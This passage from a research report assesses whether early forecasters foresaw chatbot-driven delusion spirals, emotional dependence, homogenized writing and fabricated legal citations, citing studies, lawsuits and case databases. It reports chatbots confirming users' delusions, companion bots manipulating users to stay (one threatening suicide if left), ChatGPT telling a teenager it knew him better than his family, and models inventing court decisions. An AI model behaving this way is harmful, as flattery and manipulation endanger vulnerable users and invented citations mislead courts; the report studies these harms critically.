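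Chail was psychotic by then, but Sarai did not give him the idea. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 yrs* (Lee, 2023) reports that he was searching the internet for Sandringham, a royal residence, in September, more than two months before he joined Replika. The judge, who sentenced him to nine years, found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The chatbot seems to have strengthened a plan he already had, as in most of the Vanderbilt cases.

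No forecaster could have used this case in 2021. Document Journal's article and the OECD's entry in its AI incident database, *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), date from July 2023, a year and a half after the arrest. *Risks from AI persuasion*, which raised concerns about people's bonds with Replika, appeared the same week that Chail went to Windsor.

The clearest prediction came from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, in a 2023 editorial for Schizophrenia Bulletin. He argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing that it is a machine, could set off psychosis in people prone to it. There were no verified cases at the time, and Dolan recounts that Østergaard made up examples of what such patients might say. One patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that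 he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

The second of these imaginary patients closely resembles people who later appeared in the news. After users, relatives and journalists wrote to him about similar episodes, Østergaard published a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), which described the shift as one "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". By then he also blamed training for approval for making chatbots too ready to confirm what people believe.

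Østergaard's 2023 editorial missed the cutoff. If it had appeared two years earlier, it would have been the only work graded "prioritized" for this harm. It also had the great advantage of coming after ChatGPT. But Østergaard reasoned from what psychiatrists know about delusions and the experience of talking to a lifelike machine, and he didn't need to know how developers train one.

### How the three groups did

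The skeptics did not foresee delusion spirals. Bender and Koller's octopus earned a generous "mechanism only", and the other two texts are "absent".

The verdict for the AI ethics researchers is "mechanism only". Their account of the yea-sayer effect is the best description of the chatbot's part in a spiral that any of the three groups published before 2022. But the remedies they proposed dealt with single replies, whereas the DelusionEval results show that the same model can become more dangerous as the conversation gets longer.

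AI-risk researchers did slightly better. *Risks from AI persuasion* gets a "listed", and most of their other work gets "mechanism only". But the sycophantic models in Cotra's essay were far more capable than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o could harm Torres just by continuing to agree with him.

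## Was emotional dependence foreseen?

Emotional dependence should have been easier to foresee than delusion spirals, because people were growing attached to chatbots years before ChatGPT. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a man who used XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. At first he tried out its features. After four weeks he was treating it as a friend, after seven he was talking to it almost every day, and after nine it was his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to.

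Zhou and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, presented this as a success. It may well have been one, because a person can use a chatbot heavily and feel attached to it without depending on it.

### Use, attachment and dependence

Researchers can easily measure use by counting minutes or messages. They usually measure attachment by asking people how they feel about the chatbot or how they would describe the relationship. Dependence is harder to identify. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening and is fond of it. This is only use and attachment. If he panics when the service goes down, or stops returning his daughter's calls, he has become dependent.

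*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea of emotional dependence from research on couples, where it means staying excessively attached to a partner despite finding the relationship harmful. Dependent people also tend to put their partner's needs before their own. Some users of the companion app Replika did the same because they felt the chatbot needed them.

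In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding transcripts that were purely role-play. They looked for signs that reliance had become compulsive, had crowded out other people or had weakened the user's own judgment, without trying to decide how much emotional support is too much. At least one such sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. This last figure is probably too low, because a harm such as a neglected friendship shows up in a transcript only if the user mentions it.

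Estimates of how many people are dependent vary widely with the measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence. OpenAI's weekly estimate for heightened attachment was 0.15% of users. The two figures are compatible because a person can tick a few boxes on a questionnaire without writing anything that a company's detection system would flag.

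### Seeking a companion, or drifting into one

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The threat Kenton and colleagues imagined in 2021, to stop talking, seems milder by comparison. The sample is too small to show how common this behavior is.

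Other people become emotionally dependent on AI without intending to. Someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email, mentions being upset with a colleague, gets a kind reply and says a little more the next time. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way colleagues become friends. It cites an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which suggests that many members had not set out to find one. It also cites a survey in which about 25% of US users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that about 3% of conversations with general assistants involve such support.

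People also use chatbots for purposes other than the ones they are marketed for. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a randomized trial for OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked people to chat with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after dropouts and exclusions. These participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28.

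People who talked longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. Loneliness may have led some people to talk to ChatGPT more, so this part of the trial is no better than a survey at separating cause from effect.

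The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. At equal amounts of use, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were slightly less dependent on it than those who typed, but the benefits of voice shrank with longer use. Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or a change of season could explain both declines.

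Most participants were also light users who showed little sign of dependence. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 3 million real conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over 981 people who mostly chatted for five minutes could easily miss such users.

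*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, gives stronger evidence of displacement. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues. A separate question asked whether they would choose an AI, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Daily topic | Would choose a human | Would choose an AI |
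|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Anything | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

The personal group's results were a fall of 10.3 percentage points and a rise of 11.6 percentage points, though people often quote them as percentages. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random and the non-personal group barely changed, the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. However, the shift was in what people said they would do, and nearly three quarters of the personal group said they would still choose a human.

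The personal group shifted furthest toward wanting to confide in AI, but it scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than the group that could talk about anything. A few minutes of chatbot use a day can apparently change whom people want to confide in without making them feel they need the chatbot. A study that measured only distress at separation would have missed this shift.

### A year on Character.AI

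Four weeks may be too short for a habit to do much harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Only 439 answered the second survey, a dropout rate of 62.9%.

The main reason many participants didn't return was that about 60% of the original group had left the website the researchers used to recruit them. But those who returned still differed from those who didn't. Heavy users and people who had been doing well at the start were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only using what they had measured.

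People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, which fits the idea that people drift into using it that way. Those who still used it heavily after a year spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.025 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in themselves.

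The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so unhappy people may have avoided company and turned to Character.AI instead. About a quarter of the 439 (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether, so they, at least, were able to give them up.

### The comfort is real

Many users say that chatbots help them. In a Replika review collected for *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, published in March 2020, one user wrote, "I've never felt less lonely". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a study in which 63% of US college students who used AI companions said these reduced their loneliness or anxiety.

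How people rate a chatbot's support seems to depend a good deal on whether they wanted it. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned partners at random, regardless of their choice. After five minutes of texting, people rated the AI clearly above the human only if they had chosen the AI. Another model graded the AI's replies as about equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

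Even so, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The conversation shifted people's preferences whichever partner they had originally wanted. The human alternative was a stranger, and people might have chosen differently if it had been a close friend.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, thinks these studies measure the wrong thing. She does not dispute that people feel better after talking to a chatbot. In her response for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she argues that a good therapist tries to build a patient's capacity for relationships, and that "intimacy without vulnerability is not intimacy at all". If she is right, a chatbot could reduce someone's loneliness every evening while leaving them less able to make friends. None of the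 studies above measures that ability directly.

### Two deaths and a retired model

The harm has been much worse in some cases. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues, his mother alleged in a lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from offline activities.

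Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which is not sold as a companion. Shi and colleagues quote his family's testimony to the US Senate. The family said ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the side of him that Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything. It added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

These accounts come from grieving families in dispute with the companies, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But a chatbot that tells a boy it knows him better than his brother does encourages him to rely on it instead of his family, whatever else contributed to his death. More cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a lawsuit by another mother, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI,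 one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI also learned by accident how hard it would be for some users to give up a chatbot. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Users protested again when the company retired it in February 2026.

A protest is weak evidence of dependence, because people also complain when a company redesigns spreadsheet software. But companion app users had already been distressed by changes and shutdowns. In 2023, Replika removed its erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority banned the app. Users called their companions "lobotomized", and moderators of the Reddit forum posted mental health resources, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*. When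 another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of such studies, includes interviews with 25 Replika users for whom even an update or a technical fault could feel like a loss.

### What the law covers

In October 2025, California passed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to protect vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues call it a meaningful start. The law defines companion chatbots fairly broadly, but they want it to state unambiguously that general assistants such as ChatGPT are included. They also object that it addresses single conversations, whereas dependence builds up over many.

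They would require a chatbot to tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, and would limit what it remembers from such conversations. The first proposal is easy to implement but may not do much, since people who drift into confiding in a chatbot are often happy to be doing so. Limiting memory would probably work better, but it would also remove something users value.

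Companion apps also escape medical regulation in the United States. Loneliness is not a diagnosable disorder, so an app that claims only to relieve it falls outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration. Alison Darcy points this out in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, though she has an interest in the issue because she founded a company that makes a mental health chatbot.

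### Who had already seen it?

Turkle described this harm in her 2011 book *Alone Together*, long before anyone sued over it. She had spent years watching children and elderly people bond with robotic toys and pets. She argued that such machines offer a feeling of companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to this may come to expect less from each other. The machines she studied were not language models, so the book is not strictly an early forecast. If it were, it would rate "prioritized" for emotional dependence.

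Microsoft's papers on XiaoIce are relevant here because by 2017 the chatbot was using a neural network trained on conversations to write some of its replies. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) defined a social chatbot's success as the number of conversation turns per session. By July 2018, XiaoIce averaged 23, compared with 9 for conversations between humans in Microsoft's study. XiaoIce had 660 million registered users, and one conversation in China had lasted more than 29 hours.

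Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate a measure of conversation length by asking "what do you mean?" over and over, but that people would get bored and not return. Microsoft therefore averaged the number of turns over one to six months, so that XiaoIce would do well only if people kept coming back. This solved the problem of bots dragging out conversations, which Kokotajlo treated as easy to fix in his 2021 scenario. But the revised measure rewards attachment, and it can't distinguish a contented user from one who can't stop.

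Zhou and colleagues saw some of the danger. By its 2019 revision, their paper had an ethics section, where they warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality might give people unrealistic expectations and that users "might become addicted". They asked whether a user should stay in control if she was harming herself by cutting herself off from everyone but XiaoIce. They had already limited each session to 30 minutes to force people to take breaks, and they suggested that XiaoIce could send someone to bed if they started a long conversation at 2 a.m.

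This warning rates only "listed" because it takes up a few paragraphs near the end of a long paper about keeping users engaged. But it names addiction and isolation, explains how they might arise, and describes a precaution that was already in use. None of the forecasts by AI-risk researchers, AI ethics researchers or skeptics did all three.

Two studies of Replika that collected data in the spring of 2019 found mostly benefits, although in one of them, published in 2021, attached users worried about the grief they would feel if they lost access. Psychiatric researchers also warned in 2019 that patients might become too reliant on therapy chatbots.

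The clearest study of harm appeared in December 2022, almost a year after the cutoff, but the posts it analyzed were already public in 2021. Laestadius and colleagues examined 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit forum, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They found 218 posts describing negative experiences and 144 describing positive ones. Because they had searched for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", these numbers are weak evidence about ordinary users.

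### A failure to read, mostly

Five early forecasts by worriers listed some version of emotional dependence, compared with one for delusion spirals.

Skeptics and worriers mostly failed to treat emotional dependence as something that was already happening. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned "addictive applications" as something a company might build, two years after Microsoft's engineers had discussed addiction to a chatbot that had hundreds of millions of users. People had been confiding in weak systems for years, and they could become attached to a chatbot even if it wasn't powerful.

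A forecaster who had read all of this in 2021 would have found many grateful users, some frightened ones and no good estimate of how common either was. The evidence is roughly the same today. But the evidence available in 2021 would have justified treating dependence as a leading concern instead of mentioning it in passing, and asking companies to measure it before they released a chatbot to everyone.

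The shift from using a chatbot for tasks to confiding in it was harder to foresee. Most of the forecasts that listed dependence involved either a chatbot built as a companion or a user who wanted one from the start. Nobody in the three groups described a person who opens a chatbot to fix an email and ends up telling it things they no longer tell their family, though Kokotajlo's scenario came closest.

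## Was homogenized writing foreseen?

A person who asks a chatbot to fix an email usually gets a better email. If a million people do this, their emails may also become more alike.

In an invented example, three neighbors each write a six-word notice to sell a bicycle, then ask the same chatbot to improve it. Buyers rate every notice out of 10.

| Seller | Own notice | Rating | Notice after AI help | Rating |
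|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red bike squeaks but flies downhill | 5 | Reliable red bike, perfect for commuting | 7 |
| Ben | My late uncle's bike needs love | 4 | Reliable vintage bike, perfect for commuting | 7 |
| Tom | Bike for sale cheap ask Tom | 3 | Reliable affordable bike, perfect for commuting | 7 |

A simple similarity score divides the number of words that two notices share by the number of distinct words across both. Before the chatbot's help, any two notices share only "bike" out of 11 words, so the score is 9%. Afterwards they share 5 words out of 7, or 71%. Every seller has gained, and none would want to be the only one to go back to the old notice. But a buyer who reads all three no longer learns that one bike squeaks and another needs repair. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) mathematically describes a similar trade-off, in which shared assistance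 may make each author easier to understand but reduce the variety of language across the population.

Researchers usually compare meaning rather than shared words. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

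It equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction, and is close to 0 for most unrelated texts.

### Rejected everywhere, answered alike, writing alike

"Homogenization" can mean that many institutions fail the same person because they rely on the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) called this "outcome homogenization" and measured it by dividing the share of people whom every institution fails by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use identical software and criteria, all three will reject the same 20%, which is 25 times as many.

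In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on one shared model did so only sometimes, depending on how developers had adapted it. Creel had already touched on this harm in a paper with the law professor Deborah Hellman. The harm has little to do with writing, since an applicant can suffer it even if every cover letter is original.

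"Homogenization" can also mean that models give nearly identical answers, or that people's own writing becomes more alike. This section is about the last of these harms. Similar answers from models can cause it, but may not if people use a chatbot to look things up and then write for themselves.

### How alike are the models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

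Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request will resemble each other whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which they call a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues instead picked pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

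Neither team collected answers from people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but many people might choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. That makes the problem easier to fix, but Jiang and colleagues point out that such fixes leave the work to users.

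### What happens to people's writing?

In the best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than those written alone. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained little or nothing.

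The stories also became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with access to one idea and by 0.72 points with access to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The effect is modest, but it has the same pattern as the bicycle notices. Readers found the individual stories more novel even though the collection was less varied.

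*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several such experiments and calls their support for homogenization partial. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people wrote essays alone, with a base language model, or with InstructGPT, which had approval training. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others. Approval training may therefore be part of the cause, perhaps because it favors answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that a few would love.

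For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing.

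Corrected grammar does not explain this, because suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups. A change of subject from biryani to pizza does not explain it either, because the effect also appeared in an email that had nothing to do with food or festivals. A program that guessed each writer's country from that email alone was right 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Suggestions also widened the Indian writers' range of words to match the Americans', so a person's vocabulary can grow while the difference between two groups disappears.

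In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Heavy users, who had the chatbot write much of the text, produced essays that closely resembled one another. Essays by people who used it little, or only for information and advice, were about as varied as those written without one. Compared with people who had no chatbot, heavy users were about 69% more likely to take no side. They also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

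The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had less to say. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions, whereas all three models made larger changes in the same direction. Some shift remained even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

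How people ask for help also matters. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The essays' variation in cohesion, or how their parts connect, fell by 70 to 78%, but the range of perspectives grew. Specific instructions about structure also made the depth of argument more varied. One model did all the rewriting and another scored the results, so the study shows how instructions change a text, but students might use the same tool quite differently.

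Writers may not notice any of this. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant designed to take one side on whether social media is good for society. The assistant's suggestions often arrived before people had finished thinking, and people then developed the suggested ideas, even when they had not accepted the wording. Participants felt in full control because they could edit the text.

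For images, by contrast, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, creators who used AI contributed more novel ideas than those who did not. This may not hold for writing, because open-source tools come in many versions, while most people who write with AI use one of a few chatbots.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

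Outside experiments, researchers have mostly studied vocabulary. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) tracked word use in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Some style words became abruptly more common once chatbots were available. From this excess, Kobak and colleagues estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) made a similar estimate for civil engineering, which rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025.

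Tracking only the word "delve", which became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, would wrongly suggest that language models' influence on writing was fading. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words in the abstracts of the publisher MDPI. The share containing "delve" reached only 0.3% in 2024 and then fell to 0.1%, but the share containing "enhance" rose from 3.1% in 2021 to 11.6% in 2025. Authors may have learned to delete "delve", or newer models may use it less.

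The change extends beyond English abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the combined frequency of 20 AI-favored words more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, in both the abstracts and the bodies of papers. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the shift reached Korean abstracts about a year after the English abstracts of the same articles.

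Counts like these are better evidence of how many authors use models than of how varied their writing is. Authors who all start using "enhance" could still differ more than before in other ways. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* summarizes work by Sourati and colleagues, who measured variety more directly in 880,000 texts. They found that language models kept the core content but made the texts more alike.

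### Does it last, and whom does it hurt?

It is unclear whether people who write with AI keep writing that way without it. Doshi and Hauser, Agarwal and colleagues, and Abdulhai and colleagues compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, but did not ask the users to write again months later without it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a finding that people's speech has begun to include patterns typical of language models. This suggests some of the effect lasts, but a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped write. Bhat and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated assistants changed what people believed afterwards, so at least some influence can outlast the writing session.

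The harm to readers is also less certain than the convergence. Doshi and Hauser's raters enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, and a reader who sees only one story loses nothing. There is a stronger case that the Indian writers lost something. Those who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The Indians also accepted more suggestions than the Americans but gained less speed from each one.

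Convergence matters most where a group relies on independent opinions. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews submitted to a major machine-learning conference for 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 of the conference's papers, each with one human review and one AI review. The AI reviews' scores averaged a full point higher, and the reviews focused less on clarity and significance. Conferences ask several people to review a paper because one may notice what another misses, and this works less well if several of them submit reviews written by the same model.

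### The keyboard experiment

Researchers measured an early form of this harm almost three years before ChatGPT. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people wrote 1,308 photo captions on a touchscreen keyboard. A small language model suggested the next word. Each person wrote four captions with suggestions always visible, four with suggestions shown only when the model was confident, and four with no suggestions.

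Arnold and colleagues called a word predictable if the model would have offered it among its top three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions. About 55% of words were predictable without suggestions and 61% with constant suggestions. Captions were also shorter with constant suggestions, averaging 13.9 words instead of 14.6.

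The words writers left out seem to have included adjectives, especially colors. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and omit "green". Even so, when asked which keyboard was most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, the writers chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times.

Doshi and Hauser found the same conflict between private benefit and collective loss four years later, although Arnold and colleagues measured how closely each caption followed the model, not how similar one writer's captions were to another's. But people who all move toward the words one model predicts also tend to write more like each other. Arnold and colleagues foresaw that such text would help to train later systems, so that "even a small bias in word choice could have a feedback effect". They suspected that keyboards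 already on sale influenced what people wrote and would do so more as predictions improved, but they did not claim that those effects were of the same size.

This paper gets a mild "prioritized" for homogenized writing, though a strict auditor might object that predictable writing is not the same as uniform writing. At least one group of readers at the time connected the finding to a wider harm. In *RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (April 2021), Higgs, McCallum and colleagues cited it and asked what predictive text might do at the scale of every smartphone. Their worry that it could reinforce social norms and slowly make minority languages invisible counts as "listed".

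*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (Blodgett and Madaio, October 2021) considered a use closer to how students now use chatbots. It responded to the education chapter of the Stanford survey on foundation models, which had proposed that models give students feedback on their writing. Citing a 2019 paper by Elijah Mayfield, Blodgett and Madaio warned that automated scoring and feedback "may induce students to adopt writing styles that mirror dominant cultures". Students who speak a minority dialect would have to adapt most and might learn that their own way of writing was not legitimate.

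This describes well what Agarwal and colleagues later observed, with Indian adults in place of students. It counts only as "listed" because writing style is a small part of the paper's discussion of homogenization, one of its four main risks.

### Why so few people worried

Researchers had mostly tested keyboards by asking people to copy a given text and measuring their speed and accuracy. Such a test cannot show whether a keyboard changes what people write, because the researcher has already chosen the text. Arnold and colleagues let people compose their own captions instead, but the effect they found was about one word per caption, which would have seemed too minor to list alongside propaganda or wrongful arrest.

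Researchers also struggled to find out what was happening outside the laboratory. Higgs and colleagues complained that companies held the data on how people used predictive text and had little obligation to share it. Without that data, worried researchers could show only that the harm was possible. Users had little reason to complain because they saw only their own messages.

The word "homogenization" may also have hidden the problem. Blodgett and Madaio explain in a footnote that the Stanford survey used it for both the spread of a few models and methods and the outcomes of using them. Readers could therefore think that the survey had covered homogenization, although it had barely considered writing.

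AI ethics researchers get a rating of "listed". Weidinger and colleagues described the harm in a short paragraph, and Blodgett and Madaio gave a plausible account of how it would reach students. Both focused mainly on whose language would dominate, and less on what readers might lose if everyone, including the dominant group, wrote in much the same way.

AI-risk researchers are rated "absent" on this question. They understood training on human approval better than most people did, but they asked whether a model could fool its raters, not how learning what raters tend to like would affect the range of its answers.

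Skeptics are also rated "absent", which is more surprising, because their description of language models almost directly implies this harm. If a model produces likely sequences of words, people who accept its suggestions will write more likely sequences of words. Arnold and colleagues reasoned this way before running their experiment. But skeptics were looking for mistakes that would make people distrust a model, and bland, correct sentences give people no reason to stop using one.

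## Which other everyday harms were missing from the lists?

Homogenized writing gives readers somewhat less variety. Other everyday uses of language models waste people's time or damage their reputations, and the person harmed is often not the person who used the model. Lawyers have submitted filings that cite court decisions a chatbot invented, and volunteers have spent days checking reports that took minutes to generate. Students have handed in work they did not do, and teachers have falsely accused honest students of cheating.

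### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers handling a client's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings.

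The programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but lawyers kept making it. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 149 cases in the database in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by late November 2026.

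New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But some of it may disappear, because he seems to add many cases late. The database now includes 944 cases from before 2026, though it held only 690 in mid-December 2025.

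Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, which seems right as a share of all court filings. But the database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Specialist tools do not remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time.

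Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, rather than lawyers as in Avianca. One man representing himself cited fictitious authorities to an Australian appeal court six weeks before the Avianca ruling.

Weidinger and colleagues listed bad legal advice among the dangers of false output. That warning roughly covers people who represent themselves, trust the advice and lose their case. But it leaves out the opposing lawyers and the judge, who have to search for a cited decision before they can conclude that it doesn't exist. The grade for invented citations is "mechanism only".

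Cyphert (2021), a law lecturer, came closer in *A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article*. Cyphert expected lawyers to draft documents with GPT-3, and warned that anyone who submitted its text to a court without careful review would face discipline. American lawyers already had to supervise their assistants under a professional conduct rule. In 2012 the American Bar Association had changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the rule's title to make clear that it also covered software.

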